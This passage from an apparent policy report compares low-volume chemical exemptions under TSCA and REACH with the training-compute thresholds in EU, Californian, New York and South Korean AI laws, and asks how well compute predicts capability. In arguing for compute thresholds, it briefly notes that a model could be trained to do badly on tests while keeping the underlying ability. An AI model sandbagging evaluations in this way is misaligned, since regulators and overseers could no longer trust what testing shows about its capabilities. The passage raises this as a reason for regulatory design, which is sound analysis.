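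Production figures came mainly from companies' reports to EPA. For triclosan, production was between 0.014 and 0.044 grams per person per day, which gives a ratio of 8,000 to 24,000 ppm. The table shows all nine chemicals, and its last column applies each ratio to the 10,000 kilograms a year that a company may make under the low volume exemption.

| Chemical | Production (grams per person per day) | Intake (micrograms per person per day) | Ratio (ppm) | Total intake from 10,000 kg |
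|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 6 g |
| Butyl benzyl phthalate | 0.30 | 35 | 120 | 1.2 kg |
| Di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate (DEHP) | 0.82 | 550 | 670 | 6.7 kg |
| Di(n-butyl) phthalate | 0.094 | 71 | 760 | 7.6 kg |
| Para-dichlorobenzene | 0.094 | 97 | 1,040 | 10.4 kg |
| Di(isobutyl) phthalate | 0.0030 | 20 | 6,800 | 68 kg |
| Diethyl phthalate | 0.094 | 730 | 7,700 | 77 kg |
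| Triclosan | 0.014–0.044 | 350 | 8,000–24,000 | 80–240 kg |
| Methyl paraben | under 0.0021 | over 380 | over 180,000 | over 1,800 kg |

Producing 10,000 kilograms of bisphenol A could lead to a total intake of 6 grams, while the same amount of methyl paraben could lead to more than 1,800 kilograms. Nazaroff and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the chemicals are used. About 93% of bisphenol A goes into polycarbonate plastics and epoxy resins, where most of it becomes part of the solid material. Methyl paraben is a preservative in food, cosmetics and medicines, so people swallow it or rub it into their skin.

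In a population of 300 million, 1,800 kilograms a year is about 16 micrograms per person per day, almost three times the average intake of bisphenol A. The US economy used about a million tonnes of bisphenol A a year, so a chemical made at a hundred-thousandth of that volume could reach the average American in a larger quantity.

TSCA does not cover chemicals made for use in food, medicines, cosmetics or pesticides, which other US laws regulate. The low volume exemption therefore wouldn't apply to a new preservative for face cream, and the highest ratios in the table are mostly for products outside TSCA. But even without methyl paraben and triclosan, the ratios differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

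Among these nine chemicals, higher production does not go with higher intake. Bisphenol A has the highest production and the lowest intake. A rank correlation is +1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For production and intake it is about −0.2, taking the bounds for methyl paraben at face value, and about +0.15 without bisphenol A. With so few chemicals, neither value is distinguishable from zero, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that chemicals made in larger amounts reach people less.

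The sample is also biased, because Nazaroff and colleagues needed chemicals with both urine and production data and concentrated on those likely to come into close contact with people. A random sample would include many industrial chemicals with both low volumes and low intakes, and might show a stronger relationship. Errors in the data are less of a problem. Companies' production figures were available only in broad ranges, which made many of the ratios uncertain by a factor of a little over two, but the ratios differ by a factor of 300,000.

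Volume tracks exposure much more closely when comparing different years for the same chemical. Nazaroff and colleagues cite a study of German university students in which intake of the plasticizer DEHP closely tracked German production from 1988 to 2004, and a similar finding for di(n-butyl) phthalate. Their own intake-to-production ratios for five phthalates in the United States changed by an average of only 34% between 2001–2002 and 2005–2006. If a chemical's uses stay roughly the same, limiting its volume should therefore limit people's intake. Volume alone is much less helpful for deciding which of two chemicals deserves a closer look.

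### What predicts exposure better

A regulator could combine production volume with use to estimate exposure. Nazaroff and colleagues suggest assigning each chemical a rough ratio of intake to production based on its use, then multiplying that ratio by the amount produced. The ratio might be 10,000 to 100,000 ppm for ingredients of personal care products, and 1 to 1,000 ppm for plasticizers and flame retardants. Ten tonnes of a personal care ingredient would then imply a total intake of 100 to 1,000 kilograms, and ten tonnes of a flame retardant 10 grams to 10 kilograms. These figures are very approximate, but they would at least rank the two substances correctly.

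EPA's ExpoCast project has tested how well such simple information works for more chemicals. *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project* (Wambaugh, 2014) describes how researchers infer people's intake of each chemical from the CDC's urine samples, look for characteristics that predict it, and use these to estimate intake of chemicals that nobody has measured in people. In the first round, published in 2013, predictions from elaborate models of how chemicals move through the environment correlated poorly with measured exposures. The most useful predictor was whether people used the chemical in or near the home.

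For the second round, in 2014, the researchers looked for a small set of easily obtained facts that could predict intake. They compared many combinations of uses, chemical properties and production volume, and penalized those with too many predictors. As a check, they included two sets of random numbers, which the procedure rejected. The best combination consisted of four types of use and production volume. These five predictors together explained about half of the variation in average intake among 106 chemicals, and the same five worked for every age group, both sexes and different body sizes.

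Volume therefore carries some information about exposure, even when a regulator already knows the type of use. But this result is of little use for judging the 10,000-kilogram limit, because the production data covered only chemicals made at 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kilograms) a year or more. The researchers treated all the others as being below that level, so they could not compare a chemical made at 500 kilograms with one made at 9,000.

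Broad categories of use can also mislead. The forecast for bisphenol A was reasonably close, with a central estimate of 25 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day against 35 in an earlier study. For triclosan, the central estimate was about 2,000 times lower than earlier estimates. People were using triclosan in toothpaste, but Wambaugh explains that the model predicted low exposure because triclosan is an active ingredient in pesticides, and people take in much less of most such ingredients than of other chemicals.

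The researchers applied the five predictors to 7,968 chemicals, most of which had no other quantitative estimate of exposure. According to *Scientists rank thousands of substances according to potential exposure level* (2014), a summary from the American Chemical Society, scientists knew very little about most of the ten highest-ranked chemicals.

A later ExpoCast model combines 13 predictors and distinguishes four routes by which chemicals reach the public: consumer products, food, pesticides used away from the home, and industrial releases. Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019) report in *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population* that the model explains about 80% of the variation among 114 chemicals. EPA's public chemicals database uses it to estimate exposure in the US population, according to the database's *CCD Help Pages*.

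In this model, exposure through consumer products is associated with an intake 145 times the overall average, and exposure through food with one 21 times the average. Production volume contributes less. On its own, it correlated positively with people's intake of chemicals from consumer products. Once Ring and colleagues included the other predictors, it remained statistically significant only for pesticides, which TSCA does not cover. They warn that the predictors overlap, so each one's weight is hard to interpret. Their volume data were also poor, because companies had kept many figures confidential and reported others only in wide ranges.

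Most of the chemicals in the model had no reported production, so Ring and colleagues assumed 12,500 pounds a year for each. When they raised that assumption to just under 25,000 pounds, the number of chemicals whose typical intake might exceed 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day rose from 1,880 to 1,962, about 4%. Doubling the volume of almost every chemical therefore barely changed which ones were above that level in the model.

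None of the ExpoCast models covers workers properly, because the CDC's survey represents the general population. This is a large gap for new industrial chemicals, because the people most exposed to them may well be the few dozen who handle them at work.

### What low-tonnage rules leave unknown

Even if exposure fell with volume, a low-volume substance could still be risky if it were toxic enough. It is hard to establish whether low-volume substances are less hazardous than others, because the law requires less testing of them.

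Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023) examined the size of this gap in *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*. For each tonnage band, they assessed whether the required tests give full, partial or no information on eight health concerns, including cancer, damage to genes, and effects on fertility and unborn children. "Full" means enough to classify the substance definitively or to set a safe level of exposure.

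Only the tests required above 1,000 tonnes cover the full range of concerns. That band contains 2,335 substances, or 19% of those registered. Another 4,901, or 39%, are in the 1–10 tonne band, where the required tests provide little or no information about exposure over months or years, or about fertility and child development. These counts imply a total of about 12,500 substances, although Botham and colleagues say the database contains more than 20,000. Their analysis covers what the law requires, and some companies will have better data.

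Botham and colleagues, several of whom work for chemical and consumer-goods companies, call tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate" for human exposure. They think it unlikely that large parts of the population will be exposed to high quantities of a low-volume chemical for long. They also say it would be wrong to conclude that the other 81% have not been properly evaluated, since a substance may not need every test if people have little contact with it. But they consider it inevitable that, for many substances, the available knowledge does not match the level of exposure. They propose using cell-based tests and computer models in the lowest band to provide some information without more animal experiments.

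In its *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020), the European Commission considered whether companies should have to carry out a chemical safety assessment for the most hazardous substances in the 1–10 tonne band. It counted substances known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. These made up 85 (1.5%) of the 5,744 substances fully registered only at 1–10 tonnes, and 209 (5.9%) of the 3,520 that other companies had also registered above 10 tonnes.

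These hazards have been identified only a quarter as often in low-volume substances, which could reflect a lower rate of hazard at low tonnage, a lower rate of detection, or both. REACH requires less testing for them below 10 tonnes, so some of the 5,744 substances probably have hazards that nobody has looked for. The second group is also an unusual sample of higher-volume substances, because it contains only those that some company also makes or imports in small amounts.

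Persistence is even less well understood in this band. The Commission notes that nobody will have assessed whether substances registered only at 1–10 tonnes are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), because that is part of the chemical safety assessment, which isn't required at this tonnage. Its cost estimates assumed that screening would flag 2.7% of substances and that about a fifth of those would turn out to be PBT. These rates would give about 155 suspected and 31 confirmed cases among the 5,744 substances. The Commission put the cost of screening at €750 per substance and the average cost of following up a suspected case at about €29,000. On those assumptions, finding the 31 would cost roughly €9 million.

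### The case for volume all the same

Production volume sets a ceiling on average exposure, at least for substances that don't accumulate from year to year, because people can't take in more of a substance than companies make and import. If 300 million Americans consumed all 10,000 kilograms in a year, the average would be about 90 micrograms per person per day, less than a sixth of the average intake of DEHP in the table above. A ceiling on the average offers little protection to a small group of workers or to people who live beside the factory. But it rules out high exposure across the whole population, which would harm the most people if the substance turned out to be hazardous.

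Regulators can check production volume against a company's records much more easily than they can establish exposure. EPA (2019) acknowledged in a presentation on ExpoCast that most chemicals have no public exposure-related data other than production volume. This is a weaker argument for relying on volume alone for new chemicals, because an application for the low volume exemption also states the intended uses. EPA would therefore have the information for a rule that takes both volume and use into account.

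The best defence of the US exemption is that a low volume only gives a company access to a shorter review, and EPA never claimed that low volume alone made a substance safe. EPA based its 1995 finding that exempt substances would not present an unreasonable risk on this review, the binding conditions and the volume limit. It also counted the benefits of the new chemicals and the staff time saved for riskier ones. EPA acknowledged that substances with effects such as cancer or birth defects appeared to present the greatest risks even at relatively low exposures, and it relied on refusing them exemptions.

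EPA also said that very few of the substances it had reviewed between 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms presented significantly greater risks than those under the old limit. In the exemption's first nine years, it had never had to revoke an exemption after the review period. Both facts are reassuring, but the comparison of risks rests on EPA's own assessments, and companies did not have to run new tests that might have revealed a mistake.

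A review can correct for the weakness of volume as a proxy only if it estimates exposure well. Vandenberg, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health*, argue that regulators often underestimate it. The causes they identify include confidential business information, outdated assessments and poor assumptions about how people behave. Their criticism is of exposure assessment generally. For the low volume exemption, EPA's bounding estimates partly guard against underestimation, although even a high estimate can miss a use of the product that nobody thought of.

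REACH is harder to defend on these grounds because, below 10 tonnes, a poor match between volume and exposure may go unreviewed before people start using the substance.

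## How AI laws use training-compute thresholds

The European Union, California and South Korea have compute thresholds in force for AI developers, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Each is set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold typically have to assess how their models could cause serious harm and report certain incidents to a public authority, while those below it have lighter duties or none.

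### Calculating training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model or from the computers that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods. For many language models, the first method reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs for each parameter on each token. It performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

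The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 that other jurisdictions use.

The second method is to multiply the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their maximum speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Chips rarely run at full speed in training. At half speed, a developer would need about 10,600 A100s running for ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

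Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of chip time on the faster Nvidia H100, and that the chips ran at around 40% of their maximum speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. These figures give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the first method gave.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. An honest estimate can thus fall below the 10^25 threshold when the actual compute is above it, or above the threshold when the actual compute is below it.

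Because the formula multiplies parameters by data, a small model can use more training compute than a large one. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

### Two thresholds in the EU

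The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

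The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion, but it isn't general-purpose if it can do little else. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build products on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the last two duties, but the exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk".

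The second threshold concerns systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", defined in the act as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as posing systemic risk.

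The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because companies allocate computers to a large training run in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. In the notification, the provider must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate.

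*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack. Unlike the annexes of REACH, the article does not list particular tests. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another approach is adequate.

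These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now request information, obtain access to a model, require risk mitigation, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice, ahead of these formal powers. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

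The Commission has the power to change the 10^25 figure. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception because the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" for this. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

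The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly recommend details of the model's architecture and data. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the level of capability that counts as high impact is expected to change as models improve.

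If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, much as the holder of a low volume exemption must pass new information to EPA.

The Commission does not accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating, although the safeguards can count towards mitigation. For example, a provider that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests must still carry out the evaluations. Chemical law is more lenient, since both LoREX and REACH can relax a company's duties because it controls exposure.

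### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the act, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its reach, measured for instance by its number of users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

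This power resembles the parts of REACH that let authorities restrict a dangerous substance at any tonnage. In both cases, the authority first has to find out about the danger. The AI Act makes this somewhat easier, because the Commission can request technical documentation from most providers of general-purpose models below 10^25, whereas a company making less than a tonne of a chemical doesn't have to register it. But some open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement, so the Commission may have to rely on what their developers publish and on tests by outsiders.

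### Executive Order 14110

The United States set the first compute threshold on October 30, 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put it at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models above this threshold, companies had to report to the government any current or planned training, their measures to protect model parameters from theft, and the results of adversarial tests.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even if it was trained with far less compute than a leading language model. REACH likewise requires more data on some low-tonnage substances if there is reason to suspect a serious hazard.

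The order also required companies to report any computing cluster they possessed with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, whether or not they had used it to train anything. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). None of its thresholds remains in force, but state laws also use the 10^26 figure.

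### California and New York

California's first attempt at a threshold, Senate Bill 1047, was introduced in February 2024 and originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues note that the version the legislature passed also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. This second test would have narrowed the law as the price of compute fell. If the price had halved, a model that cost $150 million to train would have cost $75 million and fallen outside the law, though it would have been just as capable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for the expert advice that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

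Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt the model). Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it on release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

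A developer has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

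Suppose two companies, one with revenue of $200 million and the other with $20 billion, each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train equally capable models. Only the larger company has to publish a safety framework. Since the models are equally capable, the main justification for the revenue test has to be the cost of compliance. REACH limits its risk assessments to larger volumes for a similar reason.

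New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has moved closer to California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments, which replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

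Congress has not imposed similar duties on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act were still proposals in early December 2026.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires safety measures for AI systems above a certain amount of training compute. The act leaves the figure to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria for how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people's lives and safety. A company whose system meets the threshold and the other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and report to the science ministry. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

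In 2024, legal scholars in China published an unofficial draft law that would have used compute as one of several criteria for identifying AI that needs stricter oversight.

### The thresholds side by side

The table lists the duties that depend on each threshold. Other laws, such as those on privacy or consumer protection, can apply to a model of any size.

| Law and status | Threshold | What is counted | Duties above it | Duties below it |
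|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk: in application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents, ensure cybersecurity | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates the model |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models: in use but not binding | More than 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output | Training compute and type of output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None of these, unless the model is unusually versatile |
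| Executive Order 14110: revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Training compute | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None |
| California SB 53: in effect since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue over $500 million | Training compute, including fine-tuning, and the developer's revenue | Release information and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework and risk summaries | None |
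| New York RAISE Act: due to take effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Training compute and the developer's revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: in effect since January 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria | Cumulative training compute | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | No duties of this kind |

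REACH has more steps than any of these laws. The EU comes closest, with two compute thresholds, the second 100 times the first. Between the two, a provider mostly has to document its model, and above the second it has to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 also has two steps, but the second depends on the company's size.

A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology, which took effect in January 2025, has tiers based on compute alone. American investors must report certain investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule prohibits these investments above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. It regulates investors and does not require safety testing.

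The EU sets no further compute thresholds above 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with fifty times as much come under the same article. The Commission expects risk assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the systemic risks, so the more capable model may well need more work. But the amount depends on the provider's assessment and the Commission's view of it, whereas a chemical company that reaches 100 tonnes can look up which studies it has to add.

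## Does training compute track capability?

The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and California and South Korea impose duties starting at 10^26 FLOP. A regulator can use training compute to rank models that developers train at about the same time by similar methods, on the expectation that more compute makes a better model. Compute ranks such models reasonably well, though less well than it did in 2023. A regulator can also use a fixed amount of compute to represent a fixed level of capability, but compute fails at this, so 10^25 FLOP can't be assumed to indicate the same capability in 2028 as in 2025.

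### From operations to harm

The links in the chain that Heim and Koessler draw from compute through loss and capability to risk differ in strength. The link from compute to loss is the strongest, because loss (here, the error in predicting data such as the next word of a text) falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, build on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

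L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for compute. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to models they have trained. If α and β were both 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term, and ten times as much data would halve the third. Doing both takes 100 times the compute, since compute is proportional to P × D. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data get. Each further hundredfold increase in compute would halve the other two terms again, so it would reduce the loss by less than the previous one did.

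Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, while capability concerns particular tasks, so lower loss doesn't always mean greater capability. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler attribute part of this to scoring, because a test may give credit only for the exact right answer. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems. At 95% per step, it will solve about 60%.

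The link from capability to risk is the loosest. Greater capability raises the possible harm, but a more capable model may also fail less often and resist manipulation better. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. The computer scientist Sara Hooker adds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that two models with the same training compute can present different risks if only one had safety training.

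If each of the three correlations in the chain were 0.8, and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

### Why use it as a first filter

Heim and Koessler can accept a weak link between training compute and capability because they would use compute only as a first filter. They argue that a rough estimate available early is more useful for this purpose than a good one available late.

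Outsiders can also check the figure. Most large training runs take place in data centres, whose operators can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation alone would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices. A high threshold therefore exempted most start-ups and universities, at least when lawmakers chose it.

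Their other main argument is that a compute threshold is harder to evade than one based on test scores. With a given design and training method, a developer can't cut compute to stay below the threshold without getting a worse model, which is presumably also less dangerous. If the threshold were based on test scores, a developer could choose which tests to run, or train a model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability. Testers would also struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, since small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer.

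Heim and Koessler point to a precedent at EPA, whose ecological risk assessments first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and go further only if it does. But that check uses a measurement of what is in the environment, which is closer to the evidence required for LoREX than to production volume.

### How well compute predicts scores

A single test measures progress poorly over several years, because models soon get almost everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. The research institute Epoch AI uses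 the same method to combine many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Nothing in this calculation uses training compute, so compute gets no built-in advantage. Ho and colleagues then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that Meta had trained in much the same way. Within each family, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

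C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168, so using ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and its much larger successor, GPT-4.5, scored 2.09.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the newsletter writer tmychow, treats eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, as a natural experiment. It uses the trend among them to predict how GPT-4.5 should perform with about ten times GPT-4's compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 matched the prediction or did slightly better. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it gained 0.49 units over GPT-4, a little more than the 0.39 expected from the extra compute.

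The relationship is less consistent across models from many developers. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP mostly did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On hard competition mathematics it added about 17, with much more scatter. Many of the best models are missing because their developers don't publish enough information to estimate training compute.

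Mertens and colleagues have the largest sample, with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On average, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds), which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, and 45% among ten major developers. Another 14% came from lasting differences between developers, and nearly half came from differences between individual models that compute, date and developer could not explain.

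Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but the exact percentage looks unreliable. They compare the best model in the first part of their sample, Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last part, GPT-4.5, and put the difference in compute at about 5,000-fold. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, during the first part, and Heim and Koessler list it among models estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the figure for Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues also put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as tmychow assumes, the true figure is probably below 10^27. Compute remained the main source of progress when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the least certain estimates, so the direction of the result looks sound.

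A regulator also needs compute to distinguish between models near a threshold, but it is less reliable for this. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to only about 61%. Efficiency varied widely even among models from the same developer and period. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. A developer could therefore have one model trained with 10^25 FLOP and another trained with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP that get the same score.

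Some models outperform others that were trained with far more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the Chinese company DeepSeek made V3, the best openly available pre-trained model of its time, with a tenth of the compute of its nearest rival, Llama 3. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so V3 would have used around 4 × 10^24. That puts V3 below the EU threshold, which the weaker Llama model exceeded. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used roughly a fifth as much compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 still scored higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, with 2.65 compared to 2.51 for Grok 4.

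Which model ranks higher can also depend on the task. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues list that model as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rate it slightly below GPT-4.5 overall. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows a similar split in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

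A single score captures much of what the tests measure. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual tests and its index, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Some correlation is inevitable because the index uses the same tests. A general score is a less reliable guide to the particular abilities that worry lawmakers, such as attacking a computer network, and compute is less reliable than the score.

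### The same capability for less compute

Training methods and data keep improving, which is the best reason to doubt that a fixed number of training operations always produces the same capability. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, though better data may account for much of it. They usually measure it by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability.

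Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that used about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model did substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used this result and the trend among OpenAI's other models to calculate that the compute needed for a given score had fallen by a factor of two to five each year.

Estimates of the general rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of two to six a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was six, but results for their three Llama families ranged from one to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance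 that the true figure was between two and 50. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch piece, added that his guess might change depending on the day.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP today. The table shows how much compute another developer would need to match that model in three years, at several rates of progress.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction over three years | Compute that matches today's 10^25 FLOP model |
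|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10^22 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
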